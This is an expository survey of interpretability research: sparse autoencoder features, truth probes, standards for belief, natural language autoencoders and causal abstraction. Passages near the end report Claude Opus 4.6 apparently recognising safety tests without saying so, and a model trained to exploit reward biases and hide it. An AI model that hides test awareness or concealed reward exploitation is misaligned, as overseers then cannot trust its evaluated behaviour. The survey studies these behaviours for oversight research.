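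A dictionary of 768 features proved incomplete. It had nothing like the feature for the phrase "make sure" found in a dictionary of 1,536, and 657 of the larger dictionary's features had no close counterpart in it. Larger dictionaries had a different problem, which was that they could merge simpler features into one. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination. The large dictionary can describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it, just as it favoured the diagonal direction in the earlier example with two neurons.

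Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine other features by training another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It expressed each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time.

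This evidence is weaker than it looks. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, and being able to rewrite a direction as a sum doesn't show that the network builds it that way. Later layers might use "Einstein" as a single unit, whatever its direction resembles. The result on completeness is stronger, at least for the dictionary sizes that Leask and colleagues compared. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task.

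### The same recipe with a different seed

Researchers choose an autoencoder's dictionary size deliberately, but the random seed that sets its initial weights is arbitrary, so it should not affect which features a network has. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed.

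The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs features one to one to maximize their overall similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it was paired with the same feature both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7, meaning the two directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. In this test, 42 percent of features passed. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30 percent passed. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

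Overlap between dictionaries fell as they grew larger and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the active features, was more stable than a newer type that allows only a fixed number to be active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of GPT-2. Features reappeared about 75 percent of the time on average, and most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, which probably raised the average. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions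 much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Stable and unstable features also had different labels. A language model wrote the descriptions, using the word "substring" for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88 percent accuracy.

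The unstable features were not just noise, because taken together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how that can happen. Describe a three-dimensional space with the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and then describe it again with

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

The new axes are also perpendicular to one another and have length one, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any of the old ones. If two features must reach a similarity of 0.7 to count as the same, the two sets share no features, although they cover the same space. If one run ends up with the first set and another with the second, researchers could write accurate labels for both. The question of which set the network really has might then have no right answer, just as a field can be mapped equally well along north and east or along north-east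 and north-west.

Seed dependence could also arise because the network has a definite set of features and the autoencoders miss them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, making each vector of 100 numbers by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. Another type recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems realistic, the best autoencoder recovered 43 percent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. So disagreement between two dictionaries does not show that the network lacks a definite set of features.

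Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features agree more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction is very weak evidence that the features will recur.

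Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two runs end up with the same features as the data grow. One condition is that the training objective has only one best set of features, apart from their order. This is roughly the point in dispute, and the shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that the condition holds for some features. Even if it does hold, the resulting dictionary would be privileged only relative to a standard that researchers chose when they decided how to penalise activity, and someone would still have to argue that this standard fits how the network works.

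### Good labels for random things

A high label score does not show that a feature is one of the network's own units, because features kept close to random directions can score almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B by giving each feature a random direction and letting training turn it by at most 37 degrees. The labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The constrained features also worked about as well as ordinary ones when researchers used them to edit facts in the model's output.

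A direction that can turn 37 degrees is only partly random, however, and training could also adjust the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. Labels describe when features fire, so they may have been accurate. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that label scores are a poor test of a feature's direction, but it doesn't show that language models will write a convincing label for anything.

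Heap and colleagues randomised the language model itself, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They trained autoencoders on the random models, had a language model label 100 features from each, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores were close to those for trained models, especially in the larger models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated trained from random models, but their models had only one layer.

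Even an untrained network with random weights can have features with good labels, because it usually turns each token into the same vector every time. An autoencoder can then find a direction that is active on "and", and the label "the word 'and'" will be correct. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector as a control, the labels' scores fell almost to chance.

The labels for features in random networks can accurately describe when those features fire. It is much harder to say that the features represent anything, since nothing selected them for a function and a random network has no task to succeed or fail at.

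Trained networks differed from random ones in a way the scores did not measure. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues first published the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title shifts the emphasis from the autoencoders to the scores. Heap and colleagues don't deny that autoencoders find learned features in trained models.

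Label scores give some indication of which features are stable. Paulo and Belrose found that features which recur across seeds get better labels on average, and Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable features as among unstable ones. But there are many exceptions. One Pythia autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The closest feature in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and its label scored 0.56.

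The two standards, ease of labeling and faithfulness to the network's activity, can also favor different autoencoders. Ghosh and colleagues trained some autoencoders on a random sample of activations and others on activations chosen to be as unlike one another as possible. The varied sample gave better label scores in 79 percent of comparisons, while the random sample gave better reconstructions.

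### The strong feature hypothesis

Networks represent some things as directions. Under the strong feature hypothesis, they represent everything this way, and each direction stands for one thing people can understand. A long enough list of labelled features would then completely describe a network. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to use such a list for safety, for example to check that a model will never lie.

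Few people defended the hypothesis explicitly, but a lot of work on sparse autoencoders made sense only if something like it was true. A Google DeepMind researcher who worked on these autoencoders attacked it in a 2024 essay, arguing in part that there is no obvious set of simple concepts for the features to represent. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a combination of all the breeds, and it is hard to say whether "greyhound" is simpler. A dictionary can always divide things more finely, until it has a separate feature for every item in the training data and explains nothing. David Lewis's notion of natural properties doesn't seem to settle the question, because dogs and greyhounds both seem natural enough.

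Labelling features by reading the passages that activate them most is also bound to miss some features. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count. If a network does something similar, the state that keeps count may correspond to nothing in the text, so nobody could find the right label this way. Even an accurate label can mislead readers about what a feature does. In small language models, the researcher found features that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages that activated them most suggested something more specific.

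The essay's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess program may rank one move above another after searching 200 moves ahead, yet have no state that represents the reason. Likewise, many small tendencies could keep a network's knight moves legal without a feature for the rule. Some knowledge must be implicit in this way, because if a network could understand a concept only by activating a feature for it, something else in the network would have to understand that feature, and so on forever.

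Defenders can protect the hypothesis by using "feature" more loosely. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features that together arrange the days of the week in a circle, and someone could count the whole circle as one feature. That may well be right, but each such change makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A reader of the essay pointed out that existing techniques probably can't distinguish a network that doesn't work with features from one whose features humans can't understand. The researcher replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't reduce to directions would count against the strong hypothesis.

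These arguments seem to refute the idea that a catalogue of labelled features could be complete, but they don't count against any particular feature. The essay accepts that many directions really represent things, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could be one of them. In a later review, the researcher regretted having been so cautious and thought the field had largely come to treat sparse autoencoders as tools for exploration.

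### Whether separate networks agree

Agreement between networks might show that some features are privileged, which single dictionaries fail to show. If networks with different designs and training data learned the same features, those features would be unlikely to depend on one seed or one researcher's settings.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the reality behind their data. They found that larger and more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when one model processes images and the other processes text.

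Researchers can measure this kind of agreement by giving a set of pictures to an image model and the matching captions to a language model. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures with the nearest activation vectors, do the same for its caption, and count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten pictures. Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once.

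Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks would seem to agree more even if they had nothing in common. The first is that their layers are wider. On measures that compare whole representations at once, unrelated networks score higher by chance as the number of neurons in a layer grows relative to the number of inputs. The second is that they have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more comparisons. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

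Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then recalculating the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. They repeat this many times and count only similarity that exceeds what nearly all the shuffles produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on the global measures disappeared. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. The remaining overlap is less surprising given how low its chance level is. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks share on average 1 percent of their neighbours, whatever the networks' width.

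Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on which inputs are near which. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange standards of agreement in a hierarchy. The convergence that the Platonic hypothesis claims is at the top, and the overlap of neighbours, which is the evidence for that claim, is near the bottom.

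This surviving agreement doesn't help much with the choice of features. An input's neighbours stay the same whichever perpendicular axes we use, as with the two sets of axes above. Two networks could therefore give every input the same neighbours without giving us a reason to prefer one set of directions to another. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and others, who found that the feature spaces of autoencoders are similar across different language models. That is closer to what we want, but the similarity is still between spaces, and labels belong to individual features.

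If better evidence showed separately trained networks arriving at the same individual features, that would be a good reason to think that something other than chance explained the match. The explanation might be the structure of the world, as Huh and colleagues think, but it might also be that the networks had similar training objectives and data. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they could converge on human ways of dividing up the world, including the ones that Stich considered accidents of culture.

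Even if different models learned the same features, the labels would also remain open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that similar internal structure in two models cannot settle what either represents, and recommends studying what the states do when a model performs a particular task. For example, every image network might have a unit that fired for horses and for cows at night. The unit could be labeled "horse", with the cows counted as errors, or "horse or cow at night", and both labels would fit every network.

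## Whether a network's states can be true or false, 2022 to 2026

When a network's horse detector fires on a cow at night, the firing is a mistake only if it means something like "this picture shows a horse", because the label "horse" alone is neither true nor false. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is also neither true nor false. If a feature with that label is active while a language model reads the sentence "Ana dreamt that the Golden Gate Bridge was made of glass", the feature could be part of several different contents.

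| Possible content | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| This text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge | yes |
| In Ana's dream, the Golden Gate Bridge is made of glass | yes, if the text is accurate |
| The Golden Gate Bridge is made of glass | no |
| The next sentence will mention the bridge | depends on the next sentence |

The label fits every row. An interpreter who wants a truth condition also has to specify what the network ascribes, what it ascribes it to, and whether the ascription is about the text, the scene the text describes, or the real world.

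Whether a false proposition counts as a mistake depends on the attitude taken toward it. Someone who supposes for the sake of a story that the bridge is made of glass is not mistaken, and neither is someone who wishes it were. So the interpreter also has to specify an attitude, such as belief, supposition or desire.

### Chalmers and thought logging

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Adding "not" to the list of active concepts doesn't solve the problem, because "kill weeds, not humans" and "kill humans, not weeds" contain the same concepts.

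Chalmers calls the search for a system's attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability", and proposes thought logging as its central challenge. A thought logger would use the facts about a network's computation and relevant facts about its environment to list the network's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log could never be complete, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, or the most important ones.

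The project is a version of Lewis's attempt to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts, except that researchers do have nearly all the facts about a network's computation. Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute over whether networks have minds. He thinks even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he counts such states as "generalized" propositional attitudes.

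He assessed four existing methods and concluded that nobody yet had a broad and reliable one.

| Method | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Finds the layers that matter for one fact, which researchers can then edit | Handles one fact at a time, gives fragile results and covers only belief |
| Probes | Decode whether a chosen proposition is true | Need examples with known answers, and don't obviously extend to goals |
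| Sparse autoencoders | List features that nobody chose in advance | Find concepts, but don't join them into propositions |
| Chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) | Comes in sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Is often inaccurate and incomplete, and exists only for models that reason this way |

Causal tracing is fragile, which is a problem for anyone who wants to call its results beliefs. In the best-known case, researchers edited a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The outputs even included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when the prompt was about a tower in Rome, the output did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could answer both kinds of prompt.

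### Boards, names and countries

Some of the best evidence for states with truth conditions comes from the board game Othello. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board. They also trained probes that could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. "There is a black tile on e4" has a clear truth condition because the moves so far determine where the tiles are.

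Chalmers describes interventions that strengthened the case. When researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. So the state carries information about the square and affects the moves in a way that fits the proposed content.

Li's team used fairly complex probes for black and white tiles, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. They add that later work has found that some of the main Othello results generalise.

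The labels differ in their truth conditions. "The player to move owns e4" is true on Black's turn exactly when Black owns e4, and on White's turn exactly when White does. Comparing Black's turns with White's can distinguish the two readings, but an intervention during a single turn cannot, because changing the tile's colour also changes whether it belongs to the player to move.

That settles who owns each tile, but not which square is which. Rotating an Othello board by half a turn sends e4 to d5 and leaves the starting position unchanged, so it turns every legal game into another legal one. As in Putnam's shuffle, if someone rotated the interpretation of every state in the network and of every move it reads or writes, the same states would still be true. The obvious reason to prefer the ordinary mapping is that players already use "e4" for a particular square, which is a fact about the players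 and their notation.

Text is harder to probe than a board because words can combine in so many ways. In 2024 Feng and colleagues studied short texts about where people live. "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru" has the same names and countries as "Greg lives in Peru and Anna lives in Italy", so a list of active concepts cannot distinguish them. The researchers used one probe to find names and another to find countries. A third, the binding probe, matched names to countries using a part of activation space in which vectors that belong together have similar values. Together, the probes produced a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

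This partly solves the problem of "kill" and "humans", because it recovers how the concepts combine. But the researchers supplied the relation "lives in" and the kinds of things it can relate. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented.

### Probes for truth

Researchers cannot train a separate probe for every proposition a language model might encounter, so they have looked for a direction that works as a general true-or-false tag for whatever sentence the model is reading.

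Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported accurate truth probes in 2023, but none of their sentences contained "not". Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried the probes on negated sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and training method. Accuracy fell even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

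In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show one way this can happen. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences about which country a city is in. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain sentences but scored close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked the false sentence above the true one.

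A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern.

| Sentence | True? | Do the places belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes |

On plain sentences, belonging together is a perfect rival to truth. On negated sentences, it is the exact opposite.

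In the middle layers, however, probes trained on plain sentences also worked on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues had earlier found two truth directions at layer 12, one that reverses under negation and a general one that does not. Poulis and colleagues traced both through the network. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The pair therefore seems to be a stage in the network's processing.

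Truth became readable only in later layers for harder sentences, which involved arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", or counting the cities in a longer list. Probes trained on simple facts generalised less well to tasks of this kind. Asking the model to judge whether the sentence was correct also changed the truth direction, and sometimes made it generalise better.

Training a truth probe on more varied sentences can rule out an alternative to truth as the property it detects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retests truth probes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark and compares them with a classifier that uses only the wording of each sentence. After training on sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*", the wording classifier got every "smaller than" sentence wrong. A probe on a model with 13 billion parameters got 7 percent right, and one on a model with 70 billion got 55 percent.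 The wording classifier and the smaller model's probe had probably both learned something like "the bigger number comes first". This shortcut no longer works when the training data includes both kinds of sentence. The two models' probes, trained on this data, scored 97 percent on sentences about Spanish translations, while the wording classifier scored 49 percent.

That is good evidence of something more general than wording, though perhaps not of a single tag for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Most transferred well between these domains, but they failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on all of them. The paper concludes that some truth directions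 in a network are general and others work only in particular domains.

The success with fiction makes it less clear that these directions represent truth. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories but false of the real London. If one direction marks both this sentence and "Paris is in France" as true, it may represent something closer to "correct in the relevant setting" than to "true of the world". Researchers who train on every domain at once may also find a direction that separates their examples but that the network never uses.

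### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state of this kind should be called a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** The tag is mostly right about settled matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** The tags fit together. "Not A" gets the opposite tag from A, "A and B" fits the tags for A and for B, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
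- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the tag works for cities, numbers, people and other subjects.
- **Use:** The model relies on the tag in choosing its output.

The standards are partly practical. Uniformity, for instance, matters because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't already know. A model that tracked truth in a different, unpredictable way for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but looking for a single representation of them wouldn't help.

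Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by pushing it towards "false" and observing how the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief. But the change to expect depends on the model's other aims. A deceptive model would also benefit from true beliefs, and would use them to give worse advice. According to Friedman and Duede, the evidence for accuracy and uniformity has improved since the first probes, but researchers still dispute whether models use their truth directions in the right way.

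A tag that meets all four standards could still mark something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves list some candidates, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being believed by most Westerners. They point out that such properties coincide with truth on any usable test, because researchers can only test accuracy on claims whose answers are well settled.

Coherence tests can help rule out that a state tags majority opinion. Suppose Ann believes both A and B, Bob believes only A, and Cem believes only B. A and B each have a majority, but only Ann believes "A and B". A tag for majority opinion would therefore be incoherent on some contested questions. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers, so coherence tests, unlike accuracy tests, aren't limited to settled claims. The test isn't decisive, because a tag for majority opinion would pass if the majority's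 opinions were coherent, and real models are not perfectly coherent either.

Truth in a slightly different world is harder to exclude. Suppose a world were exactly like ours except that the Milky Way had one more star. The truths of that world are coherent and match ours on every question anyone could put in a test, so a tag for truth in that world would pass all four standards. But the same tag could equally be a tag for truth in our world that is wrong about the number of stars. As with the neuron that fires on 1900, the standards do not settle whether the tag has a different content or is in error.

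Stich's rivals to truth usually change what the tagged states are about and leave the tag alone. If a state about water is instead taken to be about "H₂O or XYZ", it remains accurate, coherent and useful as long as there is no XYZ around. Putnam's shuffle keeps every truth value in all circumstances, so it cannot change the result on any of the four standards. A TRUE* mapping of either kind would therefore pass. Wrenn's recipe with 1 + 1 = 2 would fail the uniformity standard, since it needs a separate entry for each state and gives no rule for reading new ones.

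Researchers take the content from the English sentence in the prompt, so in practice they never choose between these mappings. Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. If so, the ordinary mapping is privileged because of how people use words. But then the four standards test whether the model believes a proposition after somebody else has determined which proposition it is.

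### Whether propositions are the right units

A network that tracks an Othello board may have something more like a map than a separate state for each fact about the board. From this map, researchers can read that Black has a tile on e4, that the corners are empty, or that White has more tiles than Black. None of these propositions is privileged as the content of the state. For similar reasons, Chalmers thinks a sparse autoencoder could not possibly have a unit for every proposition.

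Some philosophers reject belief and desire as crude categories from everyday psychology that may fit networks even worse than they fit people. Chalmers allows that researchers may have to replace these categories with better ones. He also argues that propositional interpretability does not require sentences inside the network. A mouse's map of its surroundings can be right or wrong, and he counts such maps as generalized propositional attitudes.

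This is a convincing defence of truth conditions, since a map can be wrong, but it weakens the idea of a thought log. If the network has a map, the log is one person's selection of sentences describing it, and another person could select different sentences without either being mistaken.

### Whether attitudes require behaviour

Friedman and Duede object that studying a model's internal states in isolation cannot show whether it believes something or only accepts it. They rely on Michael Bratman's distinction between the two. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance guides action and is fairly coherent, so a state of acceptance could meet much the same standards as a belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what people accept depends on what is at stake.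 To tell belief from acceptance, an investigator has to change the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model responds.

Friedman and Duede borrow an illustration from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish change their electric fields when they meet, to avoid jamming each other. Scientists studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. They missed a filtering mechanism until they watched fish catch prey, realised that prey produce much more local signals, and applied signals of that kind. Friedman and Duede think that interpretability researchers need to observe models in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, tools and histories, before interpreting the models' internal states.

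Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that researchers should look inside language models because there was so little behaviour to study. Models did not make long-term plans, and nobody could pay them to report their beliefs honestly. That argument is weaker now that models run code, send emails and use other tools on people's behalf.

The objection succeeds against anyone who calls a state a belief because a probe works on a list of isolated sentences, but it doesn't show that behaviour could replace internal evidence. Lewis's two readings of Karl both fit all of his behaviour, and a model that conceals a belief may behave just like one that lacks it. The obvious remedy is to measure internal states while varying the context. Poulis and colleagues did a little of this by changing the model's instructions, and researchers at Anthropic did more with a tool that turns activations into sentences.

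### Turning activations into sentences

A label written as a sentence already has a truth condition. One way to produce such labels is to use an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, insert the activations at those positions, and add a question in ordinary language, as *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the training questions have known answers, for example about a hidden instruction or the words just before or after the activation. Questions about what a model believes but does not say have no known answers, so the oracle has to generalise to them. Its answers also don't indicate how confident it is, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out.

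*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need known answers. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study.

1. A verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* and writes a few short passages of English.
2. A reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a vector ĥ.
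3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller.

The passages have the same role as active features in a sparse autoencoder. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. A small distance does not require the English to be true, or even readable. The English is readable mainly because, in an earlier stage of training, the verbalizer learned to imitate summaries by another Claude model. That model was instructed to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text.

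Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the sentences' claims about the input with the input itself and found that a substantial share were false. This share stayed about the same throughout training. Many of the errors were close to the truth, such as naming the wrong source for a text about Korean history. Broad claims about the topic were more reliable than specific details. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims harmed it more than deleting irrelevant ones, though both trends were noisy.

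The researchers also used edited descriptions to steer the model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to describe a mouse instead, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

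Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. A false explanation gets the same score as a true one if it leads the reconstructor to the same vector. For example, a description might read "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space, in which case the part about softening bad news could be missing or false without changing the score.

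So the check can distinguish descriptions that lead to different vectors, such as one about Korean history and one about French cooking, but not descriptions that lead to the same vector and give conflicting accounts of what the state does. The deletion test does not help, because it covered only claims about the input text. Steering adds evidence that the state affects the output, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same effect could come from a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

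The problem is most serious for claims about what a model secretly believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests and benchmarks without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model's output never mentioned a test. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the rate, while making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

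Friedman and Duede ask for this kind of variation in context, and it shows that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It does not show that the state is a belief, because a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would respond to all of these changes in the same way, as Šekrst and Geld note. Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", are about the text rather than any belief of the model.

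Researchers can check more when they have planted the truth themselves. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of supposed biases in its own training, and to hide this. With a natural language autoencoder, the agents could find the cause of its behavior without seeing the training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the fictional study that had taught the model about the biases. However, the verbalizer that wrote them started as a copy of the same model, so it already contained information about the study. Some of what it wrote might have come from that information instead of the activation.

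Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful, and recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other methods. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was prioritizing near-term safety work over a complete account of networks' mechanisms. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations directly more urgent. A monitor that puts activations into words can be useful if its sentences reliably appear when a model misbehaves, even if they misdescribe the cause, but an investigator who wants to know whether the model believed it was in a test needs the sentence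 to be true.

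## Proofs and experiments on rival explanations, 2025 to 2026

A description of an activation can be right about the text a network is reading but wrong about what the network does next. To test claims about what the network does, researchers propose a simple algorithm, specify which parts of the network carry out each step, and check whether changing those parts has the effects the algorithm predicts. This test is much stricter than scoring a label, but in 2025 researchers showed that many different algorithms can pass it, and that almost any algorithm for the task will pass if the mapping between its steps and the network's parts is flexible enough.

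### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of things and has to answer "yes" if the things match within both pairs or within neither.

If each thing is a 0 or a 1, a two-step algorithm solves the task. It first sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise, and sets B₂ the same way for the second pair. It then answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

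The paper also gives a small neural network for the task. From the inputs x₁ to x₄, its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The next layer computes

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

and the output is

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of zero means "yes" and anything higher means "no". (The last two weights have to be −0.99 and not 0.99, or the network would get the input (1, 0, 1, 0) wrong.)

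To match the algorithm to the network, let B₁ be 1 when h₁ = h₂, and let B₂ be 1 when h₃ = h₄. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to k₁ through k₄. The test runs the network on one input, replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from another input, and lets the network finish.

| | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Network | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
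| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) with h₁, h₂ from (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |

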